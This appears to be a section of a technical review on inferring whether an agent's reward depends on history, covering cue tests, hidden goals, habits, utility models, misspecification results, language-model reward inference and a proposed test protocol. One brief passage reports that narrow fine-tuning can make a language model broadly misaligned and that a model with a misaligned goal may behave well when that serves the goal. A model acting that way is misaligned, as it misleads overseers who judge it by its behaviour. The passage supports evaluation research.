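When a history policy predicts new decisions better than a memoryless one, the observer knows that the agent uses the past, but not why. In their closing discussion, Shehab and colleagues (2026) name two main reasons why a decision-maker needs memory. One is partial observation, as when an agent searching for the cookie has to remember where it has been because it cannot see into the other room. The other is the structure of the task, as when an agent on patrol sees everything it needs to, but the room it should visit next depends on the one it visited last.

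Both reasons make the agent's actions depend on its history, so action probabilities alone do not show which one applies.

### A cue and a prize

In this invented example, an agent moves through a maze. At the start, a light shines on the left or the right, at random. The agent walks down a corridor to a junction, where it can no longer see the light, and turns left or right. In every episode so far, a prize has been on the side where the light shone. The observer records only the agent's location.

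Suppose one agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the prize. This reward is Markovian if the state includes the prize's position, and the agent remembers the light only because it indicates where the prize is. Another agent gets a reward of 1 for turning to the lit side, whether or not the prize is there. Its reward machine needs one node for "light on the left" and another for "light on the right". If both agents are maximum-entropy optimal with $\lambda=0.5$, they turn to the lit side 88% of the time. Adding the light to the recorded state removes the distinguishing pair for both agents, so it does not show which reward an agent has.

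An experimenter can distinguish the prize reward from the light reward by putting the prize on the unlit side, where the agent can see it from the junction. In ten trials, the prize agent goes to the prize about nine times and the light agent about once. Each turn towards the prize multiplies the odds of the prize reward over the light reward by $e^2\approx7.4$, so a few trials are enough. An agent that valued both equally would go each way half the time.

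The agent has to see the prize, because if the experimenter moves it secretly, the prize agent still trusts the light and both agents go to the lit side.

Making the light less reliable also distinguishes the two agents. If the light matches the prize in only 70% of episodes and both agents have learned this, the prize agent expects 0.7 from the lit side and 0.3 from the other. It therefore turns to the lit side 69% of the time, while the light agent still does so 88% of the time.

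The same idea works whenever an agent remembers or infers a hidden fact. If the agent uses its memory only to estimate that fact, then showing it the fact when it chooses should stop its choices from depending on the past. For example, an experimenter could teach the mice that chose between two spouts that a lamp marks the spout giving water. A mouse that wants only water should then stop relying on its last few trials. If its choices still depended on them, the mouse would be using its memory for some other purpose, or to work out something else that the lamp did not show.

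### Facts in the world and nodes in the machine

The prize test works because the experimenter can move the prize without changing the light. Suppose instead that a variable $x$ in the world always updates by the same rule as a node $u$:

$$x'=\delta_u(x,L(s')),\qquad u'=\delta_u(u,L(s')).$$

An agent with a Markovian reward on the pair $(s,x)$ then solves the same MDP as an agent with a reward machine on $(s,u)$, except for the name of the second component. Both agents have the same Q-values and action probabilities after every history, so no amount of behaviour can distinguish them while the rule holds.

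In the coffee building, $x$ could be the contents of the agent's cup. The cup fills at the coffee machine, when the reward machine's node switches to "carrying", and empties at the office, when the node switches back. To break the rule, someone could empty the cup in front of the agent as it heads to the office. An agent that wants to deliver coffee would go back to the coffee machine, while an agent whose reward machine reads only locations would carry the empty cup to the office.

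Such a test can refute a particular reward machine, but not reward machines in general, because a machine that also reads the label "cup emptied" predicts that the agent will go back. The observer can describe this as a Markovian reward on cups or a history-dependent reward on locations, depending on whether they count the cup as part of the environment. They cannot determine from behaviour whether the cup is part of the environment, so they have to know it beforehand.

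Some variables cannot be changed without changing the history. One example is whether the agent has visited the coffee machine today. An observer may put this fact into the state or into the reward machine, and both descriptions make the same predictions in every possible experiment.

### Deadlines

An agent with a deadline can act differently in the same state because it has less time left. The observer can rule this out by comparing histories of equal length. In the coffee building, the agent reaches its second turn after either JCJ or JOJ. An agent with a deadline and a Markovian reward on locations would turn left with the same probability in both cases, but the delivery agent turns left 6% of the time after JCJ and 90% after JOJ. This comparison is enough only if the observer knows when the agent's clock started. A mouse that waits 90 seconds after its last drink times its wait from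 that drink, so two histories of equal length can put it at different points in the wait.

### Goals that switch over time

An agent whose goal changes can also behave as if its reward were history-dependent, even if each goal is Markovian. For example, an agent might pick a favourite destination at the start of each episode, either the coffee machine on the left or the office on the right, with equal probability. It then turns towards its favourite 90% of the time. If its first turn was left, its favourite is probably the coffee machine, and it turns left again with probability $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$. If its first turn was right, it turns left next with probability 0.18. The two turns are correlated because both depend on the same favourite, not because the first affects the second.

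The observer can test whether a hidden goal causes the dependence by choosing the agent's first turn. If the observer locks the right-hand door for that turn, an agent with a hidden favourite has to go left, and its next turn is left only half the time. An agent rewarded for returning to the first room it visited would still prefer the left. Setting the history at random removes any dependence that comes from a hidden goal and keeps any that the history itself causes.

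Locking doors does not help if events cause the switch in behaviour. A mouse that drinks becomes less thirsty and goes home, even if the experimenter forced it to go to the water. "Thirsty" then behaves like a node that the machine leaves when it reads the label "water". An experimenter could reduce the mouse's thirst without using the port, for example through a feeding tube. If the mouse then went home without visiting the port, its bodily state would explain the switch better than a machine that reads only the port's label. Thirst is a variable in the world, like the coffee in the cup, so an observer who counts it as part of the state has a Markovian explanation.

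### Learning during the episode

An agent changes its behaviour as it learns about its environment. Suppose it turns left for coffee, finds the machine broken, and turns right from then on. Its reward need not depend on history, because finding the machine broken has only changed what it expects from a left turn.

Practice helps separate the two explanations. If the environment stays fixed, an experienced agent has little left to learn, so its dependence on history within an episode should fade. Dependence caused by a reward machine persists however much the agent practises. The machine also returns to its initial node at the start of each episode, while a learner that keeps its memory carries what it learned into the next episode.

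Practice does not help when the environment changes between episodes, as the position of the prize does, because even an experienced agent then has something to find out each time. As with hidden facts, the observer has to show the agent what it would otherwise have to learn.

### Habits and limited planning

Swapping the coffee machine and the office distinguishes a habit of turning from a reward on labels, as in the comparison of policies and reward models. The experimenter should let the agent see the new layout before its first choice and count only the first few choices, because with enough training even a habit would adapt and the difference would disappear. The swap cannot rule out a reward for turning itself, because an agent with a reward of 1 for going the opposite way from last time behaves just like one with the habit.

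Limited planning is a less obvious alternative explanation. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead but replans at every step still has one set of action probabilities per state, so it never produces a distinguishing pair if its reward is Markovian. An agent that plans several moves and carries them out without reconsidering does produce such pairs, because its action depends on how far through the plan it is. An unexpected obstacle that makes it replan should remove this dependence.

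A short planning horizon can also distort the inferred reward. Suppose the delivery agent looks only two moves ahead. Without coffee, it is three moves from a delivery and sees no reward within reach, so it turns left half the time. With coffee, it almost always turns right. An observer who assumed full planning would find the two nodes, but would also infer a penalty for picking up coffee, just large enough to cancel the value of delivering it.

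### A utility over total reward

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, study an agent that is not indifferent to risk. Its reward $r$ is Markovian, but over a horizon of $H$ steps it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[U\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H}r_h(s_h,a_h)\Big)\Big],$$

where $U$ is an increasing function called the utility. If $U$ is linear, this is the ordinary objective. If $U$ is concave, an extra euro matters less when the total is already large.

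In their example, a person reaches the same state with either €1,000 or nothing, then chooses between a certain €50 and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. Suppose the gamble pays half the time and $U$ is the square root. For the person with nothing, the certain €50 has a utility of $\sqrt{50}\approx7.07$ and the gamble has an expected utility of about 6.12, so the person takes the €50. With €1,000, the certain option has a utility of about 32.40 and the gamble about 32.77, so the person gambles. The two histories form a distinguishing pair even though $r$ is the same for the same action in the same state.

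One can class this agent either way. In the formula above, its reward is Markovian and its objective is unusual. But if $y$ is the reward collected so far, the same agent also maximises the ordinary expected sum of the rewards

$$U(y+r_h)-U(y),$$

because these terms add up to $U$ of the total, minus the constant $U(0)$. This reward depends on history, since the same €50 is worth 7.07 to someone with nothing and 0.78 to someone with €1,000. It has the same form as the reward that Bowling and colleagues build from preferences over histories. A further choice is to add $y$ to the state, which makes the reward Markovian again.

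Lazzati and Metelli argue that the last choice is awkward for inference because an observer who does not know the reward cannot compute $y$, and would have to include the whole sequence of states and actions in the state. Even with a known reward, the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the horizon. They also doubt that a behaviour model designed for the original states would still be realistic on the larger ones.

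The predictions matter more than the classification, and they differ from those of most reward machines. If the observer knows $r$, two histories that end in the same state at the same step with the same total of $r$ should lead to the same choice. The coffee agent does not fit this pattern, because after three deliveries it turns left or right depending on whether it is carrying coffee.

A deterministic environment provides another test. Lazzati and Metelli prove that $U$ does not affect which policies are optimal in such an environment, since a higher total is better under any increasing $U$. The coffee building is deterministic, so a utility over Markovian rewards on locations cannot give a strictly optimal agent a reason to fetch coffee before going to the office. If the agent is noisy, the observer should compare which action it prefers, not how often it makes mistakes. If its noise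 depends on differences in utility, the agent above would choose €0 over €50 more often when it already had €1,000, even without any gamble.

To see whether people behave like this, Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in a small five-step MDP, for each state, step and total so far. Ten gave answers that depended on the total. Lazzati and Metelli take this as support for their model, but the support is modest because the participants described their choices instead of making them, and listing the total in the question encourages people to use it.

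Even when the observer knows the reward $r$, behaviour in one environment does not determine the utility $U$. Lazzati and Metelli construct cases where two utilities fit the same behaviour but have no optimal policy in common once the transition probabilities or the rewards change. Optimal behaviour under every possible combination of transitions and rewards would identify $U$, provided there are at least three states, two actions and two steps. They leave for future work the harder problem of inferring $r$ and $U$ together, which an observer of an unfamiliar agent would face.

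### Why simplicity does not separate preferences from irrationality

Each of the tests above assumes something about how the agent turns its reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who makes no such assumptions. They describe an agent by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a function from rewards to policies. The observer knows the policy $\pi$ exactly and has to find the pair $(p,R)$ that produced it.

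Without further assumptions, any reward is possible, because for every reward some planner turns it into $\pi$. A natural remedy is to prefer the simplest pair. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the pair, and show that three unreasonable pairs come out among the simplest:

- a planner that ignores its reward and always returns $\pi$, with a reward of zero;
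- a planner that maximises the immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever action $\pi$ takes and 0 for the others;
- a planner that minimises the immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever action $\pi$ takes and 0 for the others.

Their setting also covers history-dependent policies, because the state can include the whole history. For an agent that alternates at the junction, the three pairs describe an agent that alternates out of habit, one that pursues a history-dependent reward for alternating, and one that hates alternating and always does what it hates.

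Given the true pair, a program can compute $\pi$ by running the planner on the reward, and a few more lines of code turn $\pi$ into any of the three pairs, so none of them can be much longer than the true pair. The same reasoning applies to $(-p,-R)$, where $-p$ is the planner that reverses the sign of its reward before using it. This pair gives the same policy and has almost the same length, so we cannot use simplicity to tell a reward from its opposite.

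The result requires a programming language in which these operations are short, and it would fail in a language contrived to write the true pair as a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair for a human is considerably more complex than the three unreasonable ones. Their arguments are that human biases are numerous and detailed, and that people from different cultures, or even one person on different occasions, disagree about what is rational.

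Watching the agent in more environments does not help. The true pair determines the agent's behaviour in all of them, so a program can still compute that behaviour and build the three pairs from it. This also affects the prize test, because turning towards the visible prize counts against a reward for following the light only if the agent plans in the same way whether or not it can see the prize.

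Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about rewards and planners, which observation alone cannot supply. They point out that people often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, so people must already share such assumptions. To narrow down the causes of history-dependent behaviour, the observer can make the fairly weak assumption that the planner has no memory of its own. A distinguishing pair must then come from the reward or from something the recorded state leaves out.

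### How much a wrong behaviour model costs

Most observers assume a particular planner, such as Boltzmann rationality, and get it somewhat wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves which errors each planner model tolerates under two standards. The looser standard requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true one, and the stricter requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

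| Assumed model | Errors tolerated under the looser standard | Errors tolerated under the stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| Strict optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any other rule that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong $\alpha$ |
| Maximum entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong $\lambda$ |

An agent that prefers rooms with many exits may not fit the Boltzmann row, because it may take a worse action more often than the best one. The guarantees also require that the assumed model be able to produce the observed policy.

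None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. In their later paper, Skalse and Abate measure how wrong the inferred reward can be, using a distance that runs from 0, when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1. If there is any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, it is impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards, and they regard 0.5 as very large. They also prove that for any model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward, almost identical policies can come from rewards almost as far apart as possible. This matters because an observer can only estimate the policy.

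The two-state example showed that shaping with the wrong discount factor leaves an extra reward for arriving in a state with a high potential. If the potential is large, even a small error in the discount factor can change which behaviour is optimal. Suppose the agent discounts at 0.89, the observer assumes 0.90, and the potential is 200 for A and 0 for B. Each arrival in A then earns an extra 2, so an agent that optimised the inferred reward would settle in A, although the true agent prefers B.

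These are worst-case results, and the example needs a potential far larger than the rewards. Skalse and Abate note that a restricted class of rewards might exclude such cases, as long as it contains the true reward. For instance, if the observer knows that only one transition carries a reward, a wrong discount factor does no harm under the looser standard. They also suggest that a weaker distance or a more probabilistic definition might give better guarantees. They are more critical of a 2022 analysis by Hong and colleagues, which assumes that a single reward fits the data best, because most real problems violate that assumption.

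The theorems are less of a problem for identifying history dependence, because they concern policies that depend only on the present state. A wrong $\alpha$, $\lambda$ or discount factor still gives one set of action probabilities per state, so it cannot create a distinguishing pair. Finding the wiring of a reward machine does not require a behaviour model either, so errors in the behaviour model matter only when the observer fits rewards to the nodes. But the wiring helps determine the transition probabilities of the product MDP, so even a correct behaviour model may give a misleading reward if the wiring is slightly wrong.

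*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews attempts to make the behaviour models more accurate. Some researchers have added hyperbolic discounting or attitudes to risk by hand, and Lazzati and Metelli's utility continues this work. Chan and colleagues (2021) tried many models from psychology and found that a wrong model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model improved. This is more encouraging than the worst-case theorems, though it covers only the models they tried. Shah and colleagues (2019) learned the planner from data in a separate step from the reward, and met serious practical difficulties. Learning both from the same behaviour runs into the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified, because the reward and the planner cannot be separated using the data alone.

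## Applying the comparison to trained reinforcement-learning and language-model agents

An experimenter can reset a trained network, feed it any sequence of observations, and read off the probability of each action. This makes it possible to measure the history policy, which Shehab and colleagues assume the observer already has. An experimenter cannot reset a mouse in this way to see how it would act after a different history.

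An experimenter with access to the network can also freeze its weights. This rules out learning between episodes as a cause of history-dependent behaviour, though a network with internal memory can still adapt within an episode. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) points out that IRL normally assumes a fixed expert policy, and it instead reconstructs the changing policies of an agent that is still in training.

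### Measuring the history policy

Two runs of the network are enough to tell the coffee agent's behaviour after JOJ from its behaviour after JCJ, where demonstrations needed about 24 visits after each history. The held-out score also loses its sampling noise, because the experimenter can replace the logarithm for the one action that the agent happened to take with an average over all its actions,

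$$\sum_a\pi(a|s,h)\log P(a|s,h),$$

where $\pi$ is the measured policy and $P$ the fitted model.

This precision creates two problems. First, a network's outputs are almost never exactly equal after two different histories. If the agent turned left with probability 0.902 after JOJ and 0.899 after JOJOJ, the satisfiability method would treat the two as a distinguishing pair. It would soon need a separate node for nearly every history. The experimenter therefore has to set a minimum difference that counts.

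Second, a simulator can produce thousands of decisions in seconds, so BIC no longer guards against small effects. It makes more sense to report the effect size in nats per decision and compare it with the same figure for agents whose rewards are known.

An agent's actions after a history it would almost never produce can also be weak evidence about any reward. A sequence that did not occur in training, such as ten trips to the office without coffee, can put a network's memory into a state that training never shaped.

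### What the network can remember

A network that receives only its present location has the same action probabilities every time it is there, whatever reward it was trained on. Suppose such a network learns the coffee task and turns left with probability $p$. It delivers $p(1-p)$ coffees per turn, which is highest at $p=0.5$. At that value it turns at random and delivers one coffee every four turns, while an agent with memory delivers one every two. The network then behaves like an agent with no reward, even though its training reward depends on history.

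Some agents have a short, fixed memory. *Memory Lens* (2016) gives the example of deep Q-networks, which learned to play Atari games from the last four observations. Four observations would be enough for the coffee agent, which only needs to know which room it visited last, but not for an agent whose task requires recalling something from ten steps ago.

A recurrent network carries an internal state from step to step, so it can in principle remember much longer, but it may not use this ability. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) converted recurrent Atari agents into finite-state machines. It found that in the machine for Pong, each observation leads to the same next state, and so the same action, whatever the current state is, which means the agent played as if it had no memory.

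An agent's behaviour can also depend on history when its reward does not. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) examined agents for seven deterministic Atari games. Wherever an agent's finite-state machine branched on what it observed, the experimenters could delete all but one branch without harming its performance, leaving a fixed sequence of moves that ignored the screen. Such an agent may act differently on two visits to the same screen because it is at a different point in the sequence, although nothing in the games' scoring requires it to remember the past. Comparing histories of equal length would reveal this, because the agent makes the same move at step 20 whatever it saw before.

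Two measures describe how an agent uses its past. *Memory Lens* estimates, from behaviour alone, the mutual information between an agent's actions and parts of its history. For the coffee agent with 90% and 10% probabilities, this is 0.368 nats (0.53 bits) per decision, the amount a memoryless model loses. *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch, 2025) measures how far back the memory reaches. It computes how strongly the policy's output responds to a small change in each observation so far, then averages the lags, weighted by the strength of the response. If the present observation has a strength of 1, the previous one has 3 and the rest have 0, the average lag is 0.75 steps.

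Neither number shows why the agent uses its past.

### The training reward and what the agent learned

The designer of a trained agent often knows its training reward, and may also know the discount factor and the entropy weight. If training came close to the optimum, this knowledge removes some of the misspecification that makes inferred rewards unreliable. However, it does not determine which reward explains the agent's behaviour in a new situation, as the alternating rule showed.

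The gap is worth taking seriously in language models because fine-tuning one on a narrow task can make it misaligned far outside that task, a finding by Betley and colleagues cited in *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025). In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that goals can be misjudged from behaviour, since an agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability, and a system with a misaligned goal may behave well when that serves the goal. They therefore combine behavioural tests with an analysis of the network's internal representations.

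### When the whole context is the state

A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) based on its context, which is the prompt and the text so far. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines the state as this whole context. Any reward over text is then Markovian, because the state contains the entire past.

The same reward can be Markovian or history-dependent, depending on what counts as the state. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives each step of a written argument a reward that depends on the prompt and all earlier steps. This reward is history-dependent if the state is only the current step, but Markovian if the state is the whole context so far.

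Language-model agents that act in an environment over many steps have the same problem. *OLIVIA* (2026) observes that the history in such an agent's context grows with every step, so each decision has a different context. If the context is the state, the distinguishing-pair test has no pairs to compare.

The question becomes meaningful again once the experimenter describes the environment separately from the text. In the notation of *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026), the agent receives an observation $X_t$ at each step, acts, and gets a reward, while its policy depends on the whole record $H_t$ of observations, actions and rewards. Taking $X_t$ as the state, the experimenter can ask whether two records that end in the same $X_t$ lead to different actions. In a text version of the coffee building, $X_t$ might be "You are at the junction", and the transcript would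 supply the earlier steps. The experimenter has to decide before looking at the results whether $X_t$ also mentions the cup, which is the same choice of state description as before.

Language-model agents have further causes of history dependence. The model may respond differently to two transcripts that describe the same events in different words, so the experimenter should average over several versions of each history. The model's own reasoning can also affect its choice. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as it moved through a grid in which it must fetch a key to open a door. In one test they took the prompt from one decision and attached part of the reasoning that the model had written for another, where it had chosen a different action. Over 396 such pairs, the model gave a probability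 of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that matched the attached reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the action it had originally taken for that prompt.

If a transcript keeps the agent's earlier reasoning, a remark such as "after this I should go right" may determine the next move regardless of what happened. Experimenters who construct histories should vary the events and the reasoning separately, or leave the reasoning out.

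Reasoning also makes the action probabilities harder to measure. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model at 98,310 points in its reasoning and forced it to choose an action. The action it would eventually take had an average probability of 0.35 over the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 over the last quarter. Forcing an answer at the start therefore measures a different policy from the one the agent follows. To estimate the agent's policy, the experimenter has to let the model finish reasoning many times. With four actions, detecting a 20-point difference with Shehab and colleagues' test at $\alpha=0.001$ takes about 510 complete runs after each history.

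### Rewards inferred from language models

Most work on inferring rewards from trained language models concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that score well on a reward model fitted to people's preferences. Experimenters can choose the reward model, train a language model on it, and check whether IRL recovers it.

Joselowitz and colleagues trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then fitted a new reward to score the trained model's non-toxic outputs above the original model's toxic ones. The fitted rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. When they used the smaller model's fitted reward to train a fresh copy, 6.2% of the copy's outputs were toxic, compared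 with 6.7% after the original training and 12.4% before it.

These figures are weaker evidence about the model's own objective than they seem. The method sorts the examples by toxicity before fitting, so the observer has already decided what the reward is about. The fit also did not identify a single reward. Of the versions saved after each of 60 training rounds, eight had similarly good scores, but some mainly penalised toxicity while others mainly rewarded its absence.

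Bou and colleagues use a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. They treat each prompt as a separate one-step decision and model the reward as a weighted sum of features of the completed text. The log determinant of the distribution's covariance matrix, a measure of its volume, fell to −897 after five rounds of data, compared with −196 after a single round. A model trained on the first round's reward produced broken text that avoided toxic words, while models trained on later rounds' rewards reduced toxicity about as much as one trained on the true reward. But the distribution covers only the weights of one kind of reward, and it narrows as data accumulate whether or not the true reward is of that kind. Its narrowness therefore cannot show that the agent's reward ignores history.

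Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compare a model before and after RLHF. If $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi_E$ the trained one, their method assumes that training raised the probability of a response $\tau$ to a prompt $x$ in proportion to $\exp(R(x,\tau)/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model. The reward is then

$$R(x,\tau)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_E(\tau|x)}{\pi_0(\tau|x)}+c(x),$$

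with a constant for each prompt. They estimate it by training a network to pick out the trained model's response from a set that also contains four responses from the original.

With five known reward models and a 7-billion-parameter language model, the rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. With GPT-4 as judge, models trained on the recovered rewards won 46% to 49% of comparisons against the original RLHF models, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

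The formula is the same log-policy reward, measured from a different starting point. Any two models that can produce the same responses differ by such a reward, even if the second learned by imitation, without any reward. Beigi and colleagues also trained a policy on the same contrasts without a separate reward, using direct preference optimization. It matched the RLHF model slightly better, winning 49.6% of comparisons, versus 48.1% for the policy trained with a separate reward. The behaviour doesn't require a reward, but one is useful to them because they can break it into readable features.

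The study by Okcu and colleagues comes closest to the setting of this comparison, since their agent moves through an environment with known states. Each state consists of the agent's cell, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open, which gives 142 possible states. Okcu and colleagues assume that the probability of a move grows exponentially with the value of the state it leads to, and fit those values to 200 trajectories with 3,194 decisions. On held-out data, the fitted values predicted 29% of the moves the agent made when forced to act before reasoning and 45% of those it made after reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing. A state's value includes everything that may follow from it, so the fitted values mix the reward with planning.

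The prompt in that study showed the whole grid and whether the agent had the key, but none of its earlier moves. Like a network without memory, the agent therefore could not have shown a distinguishing pair. An observer who recorded only the agent's cell would find many such pairs, because a competent agent heads for the key first and then for the door.

| Study | Trained agent | What the fitted reward reads | Could it depend on earlier events? | Rival of the other kind |
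|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Language models, 70 and 410 million parameters | One completed output | Only on earlier words in the same output | None |
| Bou and colleagues | Language models, up to 8 billion parameters | One completed output | Only on earlier words in the same output | None |
| Beigi and colleagues | Mainly a language model with 7 billion parameters | One prompt and response | Only on earlier words in the same exchange | None |
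| Okcu and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b in a grid | The next state | No | None |

No published study appears to fit both a Markovian and a history-dependent reward to the same trained agent and compare them on held-out behaviour. The closest is the test on a simulated robot arm, where distinguishing pairs in a trained network's behaviour ruled out every one-node machine. The test checked whether the order of the targets could be recovered, but did not measure how well a Markovian reward would predict the arm's moves.

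The comparison may be easier when rewards are written as code. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose and improve reward programs until they fit expert trajectories, on simulated robots, grid worlds and phone tasks. Because a program can store variables between steps, an experimenter could run the search once with stored variables allowed and once with them forbidden, then compare the results.

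### A proposed test protocol

The protocol below is a proposal. It combines methods that the studies above tested separately.

For example, an agent might move through a grid with a goal and a marked tile, where crossing the tile causes no visible change and reaching the goal ends the episode. One reward function gives 1 for reaching the goal, and another gives 1 only if the agent crossed the tile first. With the visible grid as the state, the first reward is Markovian and the second depends on history.

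The experimenter first trains control agents for which the right answer is known.

| Control agent | Training | Correct finding |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian | Recurrent network, paid for the goal | Little or no effect of history |
| History-dependent | Recurrent network, paid for the goal after the tile | Effect of history, two-node reward machine |
| No memory | Network that sees only the present grid, paid for the goal after the tile | No effect of history, so no verdict on the reward |
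| Hidden fact | Recurrent network, paid for the goal, whose position a light shows at the start | Effect of history that disappears when the agent can see the goal |
| Habit | Recurrent network that copies the history-dependent agent's moves in one layout, without any reward | Effect of history, but the reward machine may fail in new layouts |

Every agent except the habit agent should train on many layouts, so that it learns to find a route rather than repeat one. In the coffee building, for example, alternating earns as much reward as fetching coffee on purpose while the rooms stay in place. If the two rooms swapped places at random before every turn, with signs showing which was which, alternating would deliver one coffee every four turns, while following the signs would deliver one every two.

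The test then has six steps, which the experimenter runs on every control agent and on the agent under study:

1. Write down the state description, the labels, the largest number of nodes and the features that a reward may use.
2. Freeze the network and measure its action probabilities in the same state after different histories. Start with short histories that the agent produces itself, then choose longer ones on which the remaining candidate machines disagree, as Shehab and colleagues do.
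3. Fit the four models, with and without memory and with and without a reward, to part of these measurements, and score them on the rest.
4. Compare the gain from memory with the gain in the Markovian controls. If 20 of those controls differ only in their random starting weights, an agent of the same kind would exceed all 20 about 5% of the time.
5. Show the agent any hidden fact that its memory might stand for, as in the cue test, and measure again.
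6. Move the tile and the goal to a layout that the agent has not met. Record what each fitted model predicts there before running the agent.

Step 6 is the most informative because it can distinguish a reward from a habit. In the new layout, the two-node machine predicts that the agent will detour to the tile and then go directly to the goal, even when the goal is next to the agent. A Markovian reward for the goal alone predicts no detour. A Markovian reward for both reaching the goal and crossing the tile predicts the detour, but if the tile's reward is large enough to justify a long detour, it generally also predicts that the agent will cross the tile repeatedly before finishing.

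The results would count as follows:

- **For a Markovian reward:** memory adds no more than it does in the Markovian controls, and a Markovian reward with few features predicts the moves in the new layout. The history-dependent controls must have learned their task with the same network, since otherwise the agent may simply be unable to remember.
- **For a history-dependent reward:** memory adds more than in any Markovian control, the effect survives step 5, and the reward machine predicts the new layout better than both the Markovian reward and the old action probabilities.
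- **For neither:** the effect of history disappears in step 5, which points to a hidden fact, or the agent repeats its old moves in the new layout, which points to a habit.

If an agent wanders in the new layout, the result is inconclusive, because the agent may have either reward but lack the skill to pursue it there. Any result is also inconclusive if the procedure puts the control agents in the wrong rows.

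For a language model, the transcript takes the place of the recurrent memory, so deleting it from the prompt gives the memoryless control. Steps 2 to 6 require several wordings of each history and complete reasoning runs. At 510 runs per history, 100 histories would take 51,000 runs for each agent, so a first test would probably use one small model and a short list of histories.
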